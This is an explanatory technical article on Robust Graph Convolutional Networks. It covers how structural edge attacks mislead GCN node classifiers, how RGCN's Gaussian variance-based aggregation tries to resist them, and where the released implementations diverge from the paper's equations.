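# Robust Graph Convolutional Networks (RGCN): Gaussian-Based Aggregation as a Defence Against Structural Attacks, and Its Cost on Clean Data

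## How can a few changed edges mislead a graph neural network?

The robust graph convolutional network (RGCN) is a machine-learning model that classifies the nodes of a graph. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* as a defence against attackers who tamper with the graph. It modifies the graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple and widely used graph neural network that classifies a node partly by its neighbours. Relying on neighbours makes the GCN accurate, but it also lets anyone who can add or remove a few edges influence the classification. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a survey by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), gives an example from credit scoring, where a fraudster could evade the detection model by faking connections to several customers with high credit.

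### Classifying papers by their citations

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join them in pairs. In a citation network, the usual example, each node is a paper and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. The model receives two tables. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per node. In a citation network, that row records which words occur in the paper.

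Each paper also belongs to a class, such as its research area, but only a few papers are labelled. Semi-supervised node classification is the task of predicting the missing labels from A, X and the few known labels. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the GCN for this task and trained it on 20 labelled papers per class. On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, that is 140 labels, or about 5% of the nodes.

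A GCN works in layers. Each layer gives node i a new vector, computed from its own current vector and those of its neighbours:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in ne(i)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\; h_j W\Big)$$

Here ne(i) contains the neighbours of i and also i itself, as if every node had an edge to itself (a "self-loop"). The number d̃ is a node's degree, meaning its count of edges, plus one for the self-loop. W is a matrix of weights that the model learns, and σ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For the whole graph at once, the same rule reads

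$$H' = \sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H W\big)$$

where I, the identity matrix, supplies the self-loops and D̃ holds the values of d̃ on its diagonal. The step that combines the vectors is called aggregation. It is loosely an average, although the weights need not add up to one.

Kipf and Welling stack two such layers, so the prediction for a paper draws on papers up to two citations away. A softmax function then turns the output for each paper into class probabilities, and training adjusts the weights to make the predictions for the labelled papers match their labels.

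Averaging helps because papers mostly cite papers in their own field, a tendency called homophily. *RoSA* (2022), a paper on learning from graphs without labels, measures homophily in the usual way, as the share of edges that connect nodes of the same class. On Cora, Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 81.5% of test papers correctly, compared with 55.1% for a neural network that used only the papers' words.

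### One added edge, worked through

In a simple example, a paper v has two neighbours, a and b, which have no other edges. A single number sums up each paper's text, positive if the words suggest class P and negative if they suggest class Q. Papers v, a and b all score +1. An attacker adds one edge, from v to a paper u that had no edges before and whose words strongly suggest Q, with a score of −3. The example leaves out the learned matrix W and the function σ because the sum alone shows the effect.

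| Paper | Score | Weight at v before | Weight at v after |
|---|---|---|---|
| v (self-loop) | +1 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| a | +1 | 0.408 | 0.354 |
| b | +1 | 0.408 | 0.354 |
| u | −3 | none | 0.354 |
| Weighted sum | | **+1.15** | **−0.10** |

The sum at v changes sign, and v moves to class Q although its text is unchanged. The new edge adds u's score to the sum and raises v's degree, which reduces the weight of every genuine neighbour. The GCN's weights depend only on degrees, so it cannot reduce u's influence for being suspicious, and u counts exactly as much as a or b.

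The damage one edge can do also depends on the degrees of the papers it joins, and poorly connected papers are easier to mislead. If u had already had seven edges, its weight would have been 1/6 and v would have stayed at +0.46. If v had started with ten neighbours like a, the same false edge would have left it at +1.51.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) supports this with experiments on Cora. After training a GCN, the researchers used each of six optimised attacks to change one edge per target. Depending on the attack, the GCN then misclassified between 26% and 32% of the targets it had previously classified correctly. A crude, unoptimised method that picks edges by degree and features achieved 13%. These rates don't apply to Cora as a whole, because the benchmark deliberately mixes the best and worst connected nodes, the most and least confident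 predictions, and a few random nodes. The attacks were much less effective on high-degree nodes, where undefended models misclassified between 5% and 28%.

The harm need not stop at the target either. In the second layer v passes its altered vector on to a and b.

### Kinds of attack

An added or removed edge, with the features left alone, is a structural perturbation. The attacker's budget Δ caps how many there may be, either as a number of edges (often per target) or as a share of all edges in the graph. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write the attacker's problem as a search for the perturbed matrix Â that does the most damage within the budget:

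$$\max_{\hat A}\; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_\theta(\hat A, X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$$

The loss is high when the model f, with its learned weights θ, predicts labels that differ from the true labels y. The constraint counts changed entries in the matrix, with a factor of 2 because each undirected edge fills two entries.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the model has learned θ from the clean version. In a poisoning attack, the model learns θ from a graph that the attacker has already perturbed. Poisoning is harder to compute because every candidate edge alters the training as well as the prediction. Many attackers therefore compute an evasion attack instead and then let the victim model train on the resulting graph.

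An attacker may try to make the model misclassify chosen nodes, which is a targeted attack, or to lower accuracy over the whole test set, which is a global attack. A targeted attack is called direct if the attacker changes the chosen nodes' own edges, and an influence attack if the attacker can change only edges that don't touch those nodes.

The distinction between transferred and adaptive attacks matters most for judging a defence. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against one model, usually a plain GCN, and applies it to another. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and computes the perturbation against the defended model itself. A defence can appear strong against transferred attacks but still fail against adaptive ones.

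### The attacks that recur in the literature

The simplest method is random edge addition, which joins unconnected nodes at random and is closer to noise than to an attack. Zhu and colleagues used it as their global attack, adding between 10% and 100% as many false edges as there were real ones. DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally", is only slightly more sophisticated. It removes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them.

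Nettack, from 2018, is the standard targeted attack. It works on a simplified GCN without the non-linear step, and at each step it makes the one change that most lowers the score of the target's true class relative to the other classes. It can also alter features, and it has direct and influence versions. RL-S2V, also from 2018, is a targeted evasion attack that uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to pick which edges to change. Jin and colleagues class it as a black-box method, meaning it needs no access to the victim model's weights or training labels.

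Metattack is the usual global poisoning attack. It traces the training of a stand-in model step by step to calculate how each possible edge change would affect the result (the "meta-gradient"), then flips edges one at a time based on these effects.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping it. It updates these probabilities by gradient steps, adjusting them after each step to stay within the budget. It then samples several sets of flips and keeps the most harmful. A poisoning variant, min-max, keeps retraining the model during the search.

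PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes. Cora has a manageable 3.7 million pairs, but a graph of 169,000 nodes has about 14 billion. PRBCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent) avoids storing them all by optimising one random block of pairs at a time. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, used it for their largest graph because the older attacks needed too many computing resources at that size.

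### The datasets, and why their numbers do not travel

Six graphs account for most of the results on RGCN. The table gives their homophily to one decimal place.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Homophily | What an edge means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 papers | 5,429 | 7 | 0.8 | citation |
| Citeseer | 3,327 papers | 4,732 | 6 | 0.7 | citation |
| Pubmed | 19,717 papers | 44,338 | 3 | 0.8 | citation |
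| Polblogs | 1,222 political blogs | 16,714 | 2 | 0.9 | hyperlink |
| Flickr | 7,575 users | 239,738 | 9 | 0.2 | following |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 papers | 1,166,243 | 40 | 0.7 | citation |

Unlike in the other datasets, most edges in Flickr join users of different classes, so averaging over neighbours can hurt accuracy even without an attack. In the tests of Jia and colleagues, a GCN reached 56% accuracy on clean Flickr, and 74% after a filter deleted the edges between dissimilar users. Polblogs nodes have no text features, which rules out any defence that compares them.

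Reported dataset sizes also differ between papers. The figure of 239,738 edges for Flickr comes from *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks with Redundancy-Free Neighbors* (2025), while *Revisiting the Message Passing in Heterophilous Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives 479,476, exactly twice as many, presumably because it counts each edge in both directions. *Mixture of Weak & Strong Experts on Graphs* (2023) uses a different dataset, also called Flickr, with 89,250 images in seven classes. Jia and colleagues have nine output classes, which suggests they used the graph of users. For Cora, Ngo and colleagues list 5,069 edges rather than 5,429, and Mujkanovic and colleagues use a related graph called Cora ML.

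The split into training, validation and test nodes makes a bigger difference. Zhu and colleagues used the fixed split of Kipf and Welling, with 20 training labels per class, 500 nodes for validation and 1,000 for testing. The two later evaluations, by Mujkanovic and colleagues and by Ngo and colleagues, used several random splits with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. On Pubmed, the fixed split provides 60 training labels, while a 10% split provides nearly 2,000.

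The same undefended GCN therefore scores differently in different papers. On clean Pubmed, it scored 79.0% in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues and 85.7% in those of Jia and colleagues. This 6.7-point gap, which involves no attack or defence, could be larger than the entire effect of many defences.

Accuracy under attack is even harder to compare across papers, because it also depends on which nodes the attacker targets. Zhu and colleagues aimed their targeted attacks only at test nodes with more than ten edges, which are harder to mislead, whereas Ngo and colleagues deliberately included the weakest nodes. In one of Ngo and colleagues' comparisons, properly tuning the victim model's settings changed an attack's success by about 15% on average. Results can be safely compared only between models in the same paper, on the same split and under the same attack.

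### Where RGCN came from

RGCN combined two lines of work from 2018. The attacks Nettack and RL-S2V had just shown how easily a GCN could be misled. Meanwhile, Graph2Gauss, by Bojchevski and Günnemann, represented each node as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance, where earlier methods had used a single point. Dingyuan Zhu, Peng Cui and two co-authors did something similar in *Deep Variational Network Embedding in Wasserstein Space*. Neither method was built as a defence. Zhu and colleagues then put such distributions inside a GCN, supposing that the variance could absorb the effect of an attack.

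They presented RGCN at the KDD conference in Anchorage in August 2019 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to study how to make GCNs robust. If they were first, it was by a narrow margin. A preprint from May 2019 had already proposed a GCN hardened against evasion attacks, and two more papers proposed defences at IJCAI in Macao, which opened two days after KDD closed.

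RGCN trains on whatever graph it receives, and its defence lies in its architecture. In a later paper, Jia and colleagues at one point incorrectly call it adversarial training, which means training on deliberately perturbed graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues more accurately place it among the methods that use a probabilistic model to adjust edge weights.

RGCN is easily confused with R-GCN, the usual abbreviation for the relational graph convolutional network that Schlichtkrull and colleagues introduced in 2018. R-GCN handles graphs with several types of edge, such as "born in" and "works for" in a database of facts. It learns separate weights for each type and does not address attacks.

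## How does RGCN aggregate Gaussian representations?

RGCN keeps the GCN's degree-based factors and multiplies each neighbour's message by a second factor, which shrinks as that neighbour's variance grows. Unlike a GCN, RGCN can therefore discount a suspicious neighbour, provided that the neighbour has a high variance. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) explain in *DeepRobust*, the manual for a software library of attacks and defences, that a model may be less certain about nodes involved in an attack, and that a variance can express this uncertainty.

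### A mean and a variance for each node

Where a GCN layer gives node i one vector, an RGCN layer gives it two of equal length, a mean μ and a variance σ. Together they describe a Gaussian (normal) distribution:

$$h_i \sim N\big(\mu_i,\ \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_i)\big)$$

diag(σ) is a covariance matrix with the variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the dimensions vary independently. This keeps the model small. With 16 dimensions, a full covariance matrix would need 136 separate numbers per node, while the diagonal needs 16. Zhu and colleagues use σ for the variance, not the standard deviation. From here on, σ has that meaning, and ρ is the non-linear function written as σ in the GCN formula above.

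The input features are plain vectors with no variance attached. The first layer therefore computes both quantities from the feature matrix X, using two separate learned matrices:

$$M^{(1)} = \rho\big(X W_\mu^{(0)}\big), \qquad \Sigma^{(1)} = \rho\big(X W_\sigma^{(0)}\big)$$

M and Σ hold the means and variances of all nodes, one row per node. For the means, ρ is the ELU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number x into eˣ − 1. For the variances, ρ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero so that no variance is negative.

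RGCN's first layer is a fully connected layer, which uses each node's own features and ignores the edges. In a citation network, two papers with the same words therefore get the same mean and variance, whatever they cite. After training, an attacker who adds an edge cannot change any first-layer variance, so a high variance can indicate unusual text but not newly added citations. A poisoning attack can still affect these variances indirectly by changing the learned weight matrices.

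### Adding Gaussians

Aggregation needs a rule for summing distributions. If several Gaussian variables are independent, any sum of them with fixed weights w is also Gaussian:

$$\sum_j w_j h_j \sim N\Big(\sum_j w_j\mu_j,\ \mathrm{diag}\Big(\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j\Big)\Big)$$

The weights appear squared in the variance because variance measures squared distance from the mean. Halving a variable halves its distance from the mean and so quarters its variance. Averaging six independent messages gives each a weight of 1/6, so if each message has variance 0.1, the average has variance 6 × 0.1/36, or about 0.017.

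The independence assumption affects only the variance. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, whether or not the variables are correlated. But the variance of a weighted sum of correlated variables includes an extra term for each pair, equal to twice the product of their weights and their covariance. If the six messages in the example were perfectly correlated, their average would have a variance of 0.1, six times what the formula gives.

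Zhu and colleagues assume that all hidden representations are independent, explaining in a footnote that this keeps the computation tractable. The assumption is consistent for the first-layer Gaussians, since each comes from one node's features alone, but it no longer holds after one aggregation. If papers v and a cite each other, v's sum contains a's message and a's sum contains v's, so the two results share part of their randomness. A second aggregation that treats them as independent ignores this dependence.

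### The variance-based weight

RGCN gives node j the weight

$$\alpha_j = \exp(-\gamma\,\sigma_j)$$

With γ = 1, a variance of 0 gives a weight of 1, a variance of 0.1 gives 0.90, a variance of 1 gives 0.37 and a variance of 2 gives 0.14. The aggregated mean and variance at node i are then

$$\mu_{ne(i)} = \sum_{j\in ne(i)} \frac{\mu_j\odot\alpha_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}}, \qquad \sigma_{ne(i)} = \sum_{j\in ne(i)} \frac{\sigma_j\odot\alpha_j\odot\alpha_j}{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$$

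where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The whole weight on a message is α divided by the square root of the two degrees, and the sum rule squares all of it for the variance. This is why α appears twice on the right and the square root disappears. The rule requires fixed weights, and α qualifies because it depends on the variance of node j, which is a definite number, and not on any random draw from j's distribution.

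Since σ is a vector, α is too, so RGCN down-weights each dimension separately. A neighbour with variances of 0.1 and 2 in two dimensions passes on 90% of its mean in the first and 14% in the second.

The relative weight of two neighbours' messages depends on the difference between their variances. The ratio of the weights is exp(−γ(σ₁ − σ₂)), so at γ = 1 small differences have little effect, and a neighbour's variance must exceed another's by about 0.69 before its message counts half as much.

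RGCN gives each sending node a single weight that applies to all its edges. In the earlier example of a false citation between v and u, it can reduce u's influence on v only by reducing u's influence on all its neighbours, including the papers that genuinely cite it. RGCN also does not compare the two nodes that an edge connects. If an attacker connects v to a typical, low-variance paper from another field, the formula does not penalise the false edge.

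RGCN applies the same discount to a node's own message, because ne(i) includes i. Zhu and colleagues expect attacked nodes to have large variances. If the target of a structural perturbation has large variances, RGCN also discounts the target's own features, which the attacker has not changed.

### Six messages, worked through

Suppose a target node averages six messages, each with a degree factor of 1/6. Four are clean, including the target's own, and have mean +1 and variance 0.1. The other two come from false edges and have mean −1. A GCN would compute (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.333. With γ = 1, RGCN's result depends on the variance of the two messages from false edges.

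| | Adversarial variance 0.2 | Adversarial variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each clean message | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Weight of each adversarial message | 0.819 | 0.135 |
| Mean without variance weights | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Mean with variance weights** | **0.330** | **0.558** |
| Mean if the weights were rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.377 | 0.861 |
| Variance with variance weights | 0.017 | 0.011 |

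With an adversarial variance of 2, the weighting undoes part of the attack. With a variance of 0.2, which is still twice the clean value, the result is slightly lower than with no defence. The weighting reduces adversarial messages by 18% and clean ones by 10%, but there are four clean messages, so their total reduction is larger.

The clean messages shrink because RGCN does not renormalise its weights. Many attention mechanisms divide the weights by their sum, so reducing one neighbour's weight increases the others'. RGCN does not redistribute the lost weight, so the whole sum moves towards zero. The false edges also remain in the target's degree count. Even if RGCN gave both adversarial messages a weight of zero, the result would be 0.603, whereas an average over the four clean messages alone, with the same variance weights, would be 0.905.

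The shrinkage varies between nodes and dimensions, so it can change which class scores highest, whereas shrinking every score by the same proportion would not. A paper whose genuine neighbours have high variances ends up with a weaker signal than one whose neighbours have low variances. Raising the target's own variance from 0.1 to 2 would also reduce the result in the right-hand column from 0.558 to 0.430.

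Raising γ does not solve the problem. With an adversarial variance of 2 and γ = 5, the false messages almost vanish, but each clean message keeps only 61% of its strength and the result drops to 0.404. Zhu and colleagues also saw lower accuracy when γ was too large, and they suggest this happens because the model blocks messages along real edges too.

The last row of the table shows a more surprising effect. Before the degree factors, a neighbour adds σ·exp(−2γσ) to the target's variance, which at γ = 1 rises until σ reaches 0.5 and then falls. A neighbour with variance 2 therefore adds less variance (0.037) than a clean neighbour with variance 0.1 (0.082). The target's variance would be 0.014 if all six messages were clean, but with two highly suspicious neighbours it is 0.011. The target therefore looks more trustworthy to the next layer, at least before that layer's learned matrix rescales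 the numbers. This does not fit well with the idea that the variances absorb the effects of an attack, because the weighting that suppresses suspicious messages also removes most of the variance that marks them as suspicious.

### From the sum to the next layer

The GCN's remaining steps, the learned matrix and the non-linear function, are harder to apply to a Gaussian, because a Gaussian passed through ELU or ReLU is no longer Gaussian. Zhu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by transforming the mean and variance vectors directly, each with its own matrix. For the whole graph, the layer reads

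$$M^{(l+1)} = \rho\Big(\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}\big(M^{(l)}\odot\alpha^{(l)}\big)W_\mu^{(l)}\Big)$$

$$\Sigma^{(l+1)} = \rho\Big(\tilde D^{-1}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1}\big(\Sigma^{(l)}\odot\alpha^{(l)}\odot\alpha^{(l)}\big)W_\sigma^{(l)}\Big)$$

with α⁽ˡ⁾ = exp(−γΣ⁽ˡ⁾), taken entry by entry.

This shortcut changes what the variances mean. In probability theory, multiplying a Gaussian by a matrix multiplies its variances by the squared entries of that matrix and introduces covariances between the new dimensions. RGCN instead learns a separate matrix for the variances, which is unrelated to the one for the means and can contain negative entries. After this step, σ is no longer the variance of any quantity derived from the inputs. It is better understood as a second set of learned features that passes along edges by a variance-like rule and controls how much each node contributes to aggregation.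 The derivation does not guarantee that a high value indicates uncertainty, let alone an attack, because that depends on how training shapes the variances.

### Sampling and the training loss

The final layer has one dimension per class. For each node, RGCN samples a vector z from the final Gaussian and applies softmax to it, as a GCN does to its output.

Random draws create a difficulty for training, which needs to know how a small change in each learned weight would alter the loss. The usual solution is the reparameterisation trick. The model draws standard Gaussian noise ε, which does not depend on any learned weight, and then computes

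$$z_i = \mu_i^{(L)} + \epsilon\odot\sqrt{\sigma_i^{(L)}}$$

This z has exactly the required distribution. For a fixed ε, it is a deterministic function of the means and variances, so gradients can be backpropagated through it to the learned matrices.

The total loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{cls} + \beta_1\sum_{i=1}^{N} KL\big(N(\mu_i^{(1)},\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_i^{(1)}))\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) + \beta_2\Big(\|W_\mu^{(0)}\|_2^2 + \|W_\sigma^{(0)}\|_2^2\Big)$$

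The classification loss is the same cross-entropy as in a GCN. For each labelled node, it adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class, so a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Noise in the output makes confident, correct predictions harder, so training favours small output variances for labelled nodes.

The KL penalty works in the opposite direction when variances are small. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, here the standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For a diagonal Gaussian it has a simple form:

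$$KL = \tfrac12\sum_k\big(\sigma_k + \mu_k^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_k\big)$$

When the mean is zero, the penalty per dimension is 0 for a variance of 1, 0.15 for a variance of 2 and 0.70 for a variance of 0.1. The penalty thus discourages the model from shrinking its variances to zero, which would make every α equal to 1 and RGCN close to a GCN. It applies to every node, labelled or not, but only in the first layer.

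The penalty influences which Gaussian the first layer produces. Zhu and colleagues say it ensures that the representations are Gaussian, and that deeper layers need no penalty because they are Gaussian by construction. That description is loose, because the first layer already outputs a mean and a variance, which define a Gaussian whatever their values. The penalty also pulls the variances towards 1, and at γ = 1 a variance of 1 would cut every message to 37% of its strength.

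The last term in the loss, the L2 penalty, discourages large entries in the two first-layer matrices, as in the original GCN. The loss has no term for attacks, and no edges are labelled as false during training, so any link between high variance and perturbation has to come from the classification task and the pull towards the standard Gaussian.

### Settings and computing cost

Zhu and colleagues used the same settings on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed:

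| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 2 |
| Hidden units | 16 means and 16 variances |
| γ | 1 |
| β₁ (KL penalty) and β₂ (L2 penalty) | 0.0005 each |
| Dropout | 0.6 |
| Training | Adam optimiser, learning rate 0.01, 200 epochs with early stopping |

Dropout randomly sets a share of the inputs (here 60%) to zero at each training step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one of them.

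RGCN's hidden layer has 16 means and 16 variances, which makes it a fair match in size for the GCN baseline with its 32 hidden units. On Cora, which has 1,433 word features and seven classes, both models have exactly 46,080 learned weights if neither uses bias terms. However, RGCN has only half as many dimensions to represent what a paper is about.

For a graph with N nodes, M edges and layers of length f, the running time is

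$$O\Big(M\sum_{l=0}^{L} f_l + N\sum_{l=1}^{L} f_{l-1}f_l\Big)$$

The M term covers passing messages along edges, and the N term covers multiplying each node's vector by the learned matrices. Both are linear, so a graph with twice as many nodes and edges takes about twice as long, and no step compares every node with every other. On Cora, the matrix multiplications account for most of the computation. The two in the first layer take about 124 million steps if the software processes every entry of the feature table, including zeros, while sending 16 means and 16 variances along every edge and self-loop takes about 0.4 million. A GCN has the same order of growth, but the two models can still differ in speed, and measured times and memory depend on the implementation.

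### How the released code differs from the equations

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues released a TensorFlow "sample implementation" adapted from Thomas Kipf's GCN code. Most later researchers who test RGCN have used some version of this code rather than implementing the equations themselves, so the differences between the code and the equations affect what the published results measure.

Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the original RGCN code with the version in the DeepRobust library and found that the two match but differ slightly from the paper. In both implementations, every layer multiplies by the learned matrices and applies ELU or ReLU before it computes the variance weights and aggregates. The paper's equations for a Gaussian layer put the weighting and aggregation first.

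The paper and the code order the steps differently, but the steps are nearly the same. A two-layer model that follows the paper applies a matrix, an activation, weighting, aggregation, a second matrix and a second activation. The code performs the same six steps, then weights and aggregates once more. Read literally, the paper's two-layer RGCN therefore aggregates only once, and its prediction for a document draws only on documents one citation away. The code aggregates twice and draws on documents up to two citations away, like the GCN it is compared with.

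This extra step matters for the defence. In the literal two-layer model, the only variance weights come from the first layer, where variances depend on features alone, so an evasion attack could not change them. In the code, the second set of weights comes from variances that have already passed along the edges, so a false edge can influence them. The second set also acts directly on the class scores, because each output dimension stands for a class. RGCN can then discount a neighbour's contribution to one class while leaving its contribution to another almost intact.

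A third implementation, from GraphWar, a PyTorch library now called GreatX, differs more. Its layer follows the same order as the authors' code and also does not renormalise the weights. It squares the entries of the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix to get the variance factors, which matches the paper's formula for ordinary graphs with edges of 0 or 1. Several other choices, however, change the model.

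| | Equations in the paper | Authors' code and DeepRobust | GreatX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregations in a two-layer model | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Function applied to the means | ELU | ELU | ReLU |
| Bias terms | none | none | yes, by default |
| Where the KL penalty applies | first layer, before aggregation | first layer, before aggregation | first layer, after aggregation |
| Variance that the KL penalty favours | 1 | 1 | as large as possible |
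| γ in the first aggregation | as set | as set | always 1 |

The entry on favoured variance comes from what looks like a sign error. The standard formula for the KL penalty subtracts the variance inside a bracket with a minus sign in front, but GreatX adds it. As a result, the penalty keeps falling as the variance grows, instead of pulling it towards 1 as it does in the paper, and only the classification loss restrains the variance. The error may do little damage in practice, because the code also averages the penalty over dimensions where the paper sums them, which makes its effect on each of the default 32 dimensions 32 times weaker for the same coefficient. The older GraphWar version of the model has no KL term in its code.

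Setting γ to 0 should switch off the variance weights, which is the natural way to test whether they help. However, GreatX passes the user's value to every layer except the first, which stays at its default of 1. Comparing γ = 0 with γ = 1 in this library would therefore test only the variance weights in later layers and could understate what the weighting contributes.

Model size also varies. GreatX defaults to a dropout of 0.5 and to 32 means and 32 variances, which doubles the number of learned weights on Cora relative to the published setting. DeepRobust's *Introduction to Graph Defense with Examples* sets the hidden size to 32 for RGCN and 16 for the GCN trained on the same attacked graph. Anyone who copies that example compares models of different sizes, which may explain part of any difference in accuracy.

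### Does the sampling stop after training?

Zhu and colleagues define RGCN's predicted labels as the softmax of the sampled z and give no separate formula for testing. A trained model could instead use the mean μ of each class score, which would remove the output noise from its final predictions, just as dropout's randomness is switched off after training. Mujkanovic and colleagues also describe sampling as a step in computing the class scores and make no exception for test time.

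In GreatX, the noise stays on during evaluation. The function that computes the output draws new noise every time it runs, without checking whether the model is in training or evaluation mode. The same trained model can therefore classify the same node differently on two runs, even if the graph has not changed.

Sampling is more likely to rank the classes wrongly when the noise is large relative to the gap between their mean scores. In an example with only two classes, P and Q, a node's mean score is 1 higher for P. If both scores have a variance of 0.1, the sampled score for Q is higher about 1% of the time. If both have a variance of 1, this rises to 24%. Shrinkage from unnormalised weights makes these errors more frequent when it narrows the gap between the means without reducing the variances as much.

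Sampling at test time thus adds errors unrelated to the attack or the graph, especially on nodes with uncertain or closely matched scores. Predicting from the means removes these errors, and averaging many draws reduces them. An evaluator who does neither should at least repeat the test on each trained model, because a single pass could count a node as successfully attacked when only the sampling noise has changed.

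## Does high variance identify perturbed neighbours?

RGCN's training loss has no term for attacks, so only experiments can show whether a high variance marks a perturbed node. Zhu and colleagues expect it to, because attackers tend to connect nodes from different communities, and such edges are abnormal compared with the rest of the graph. They tested this by tracking the variances of attacked nodes and by switching off the variance-based weights. Both results favour RGCN, but testing the claim directly would require comparing the variances of false and genuine neighbours, which neither experiment did.

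### The variances of attacked nodes

For the first test, Zhu and colleagues attacked nodes in Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed with the direct version of Nettack and retrained RGCN on the attacked graphs. They plotted the average first-layer variance of the targets against the number of changes, up to ten per node. The variance rose with the number of changes. They call the increase significant and mention similar patterns in unspecified "other cases". The plot's vertical axis runs from about 0.14 to 0.26, so no dataset's average can have risen by more than about 0.12.

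These are the variances of the targets, not of the nodes the attacker connected to them. To protect a target, RGCN has to discount the messages that arrive along false edges, and the weight of each message depends on the variance of the node that sends it. A higher variance at the target weakens the messages it sends to its neighbours. That fits the authors' second aim, to stop an attack from spreading, but it does not help the target, whose message to itself also shrinks.

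The plot also lacks a control group. If retraining on an attacked graph raised the variances of untouched nodes by the same amount, the relative weights of attacked and untouched nodes would not change.

### What could raise a first-layer variance?

The first layer in the paper's equations ignores edges, so the targets' variances could change only through retraining, which an evasion attack does not involve. If the unspecified "other cases" include RL-S2V, the evasion attack in the same paper, a rise in variance there would mean that the authors measured something other than the variance in their equations.

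Retraining could raise a target's variance indirectly. A false edge may bring the target close enough to labelled papers from another class for its messages to cause classification errors. Training can reduce those errors by raising the variances associated with the target's words. But all papers share the same learned matrix, so papers with similar words would also get higher variances and therefore less weight. If the researchers attacked one target at a time, as their description suggests, ten changes affect less than 0.2% of Cora's edges, so an increase anywhere near 0.12 would be surprising.

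The released code suggests another explanation. Its first layer also aggregates, so "first-layer variance" could mean the variance before aggregation or the variance after it. Only the variance after aggregation responds directly to false edges.

A propagated variance could rise under Nettack even if the false neighbours looked ordinary, because the propagation weights depend on node degree. If all nodes have the same variance and degree d̃, the propagated variance is proportional to 1/d̃, so well-connected nodes get lower values. False edges also raise the target's degree, but an edge to a poorly connected node adds more variance than an edge to a well-connected one. *DeepInsight* (2021), a study of attack patterns, found that Nettack prefers to link its targets to low-degree nodes in sparse graphs such as Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed.

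In a worked example, a target paper has 11 neighbours with four edges each, and all papers have the same first-layer variance. Adding false edges from the target to ten papers that previously had one edge each raises the target's propagated variance by 33%. If those ten papers previously had four edges each, the variance falls by 7%. The change in variance would then depend on the new neighbours' degrees, not on whether they belong to the wrong class.

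The size of the plotted values argues against this explanation, however. Before the degree factors, a neighbour passes on a variance of σ exp(−2γσ). Its derivative is

$$\frac{d}{d\sigma}\,\sigma e^{-2\gamma\sigma} = (1-2\gamma\sigma)\,e^{-2\gamma\sigma}$$

which is zero at σ = 1/(2γ). The most that any neighbour can pass on is therefore 1/(2eγ), or 0.184 at γ = 1. A target's propagated variance is the average of these amounts, each divided by the sender's d̃. Every neighbour has at least its edge to the target and its self-loop, so its d̃ is at least 2. Hence

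$$\sigma_{ne(i)} = \frac{1}{\tilde d_i}\sum_{j\in ne(i)}\frac{\sigma_j e^{-2\gamma\sigma_j}}{\tilde d_j} \;\le\; \frac{0.184}{2} = 0.092$$

The plot's axis starts at about 0.14, well above this limit. Unless the plot shows a rescaled quantity, such as a standard deviation, or uses a different γ, it cannot show the propagated first-layer variances. If it doesn't, retraining is the more likely cause of the increase, even though few edges changed. Repeating the experiment with frozen weights, and again with retraining after the same number of random edge changes, would determine whether retraining is the cause.

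### How much would such a gap change the weights?

The most favourable reading of the plot is that perturbed neighbours, like the plotted targets, have variances up to 0.12 higher than clean ones. At γ = 1, the ratio between their weights is then

$$\frac{e^{-0.26}}{e^{-0.14}} = e^{-0.12} \approx 0.89$$

A false neighbour would keep at least 89% of the influence of a genuine one with the same degree. In the earlier six-message example, variances of 0.14 and 0.26 give a mean of 0.32, compared with 0.33 without weighting. Halving the false neighbours' relative influence would require γ ≈ 5.8, assuming that retraining with that value left the variances unchanged.

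An average gap can hide larger gaps in single dimensions. RGCN's hidden layer has 16 variances per node, so an average gap of 0.12 could come from a gap of 1.92 in one dimension and none in the other 15. The weight in that dimension would fall to 15% of the clean value, which could matter if the dimension carried most of the misleading signal. But the average weight ratio across all 16 dimensions would be 0.95, a weaker discount than the 0.89 that results from a gap of 0.12 in every dimension. The exponential function is convex, so for a given average gap, the average ratio is lowest when the gap is the same in every dimension.

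Averages over nodes also need careful interpretation, because a few targets with very high variances could produce the same curve as a small increase in all of them. If only a few targets had high variances, RGCN would suppress those effectively and leave the rest almost unchanged.

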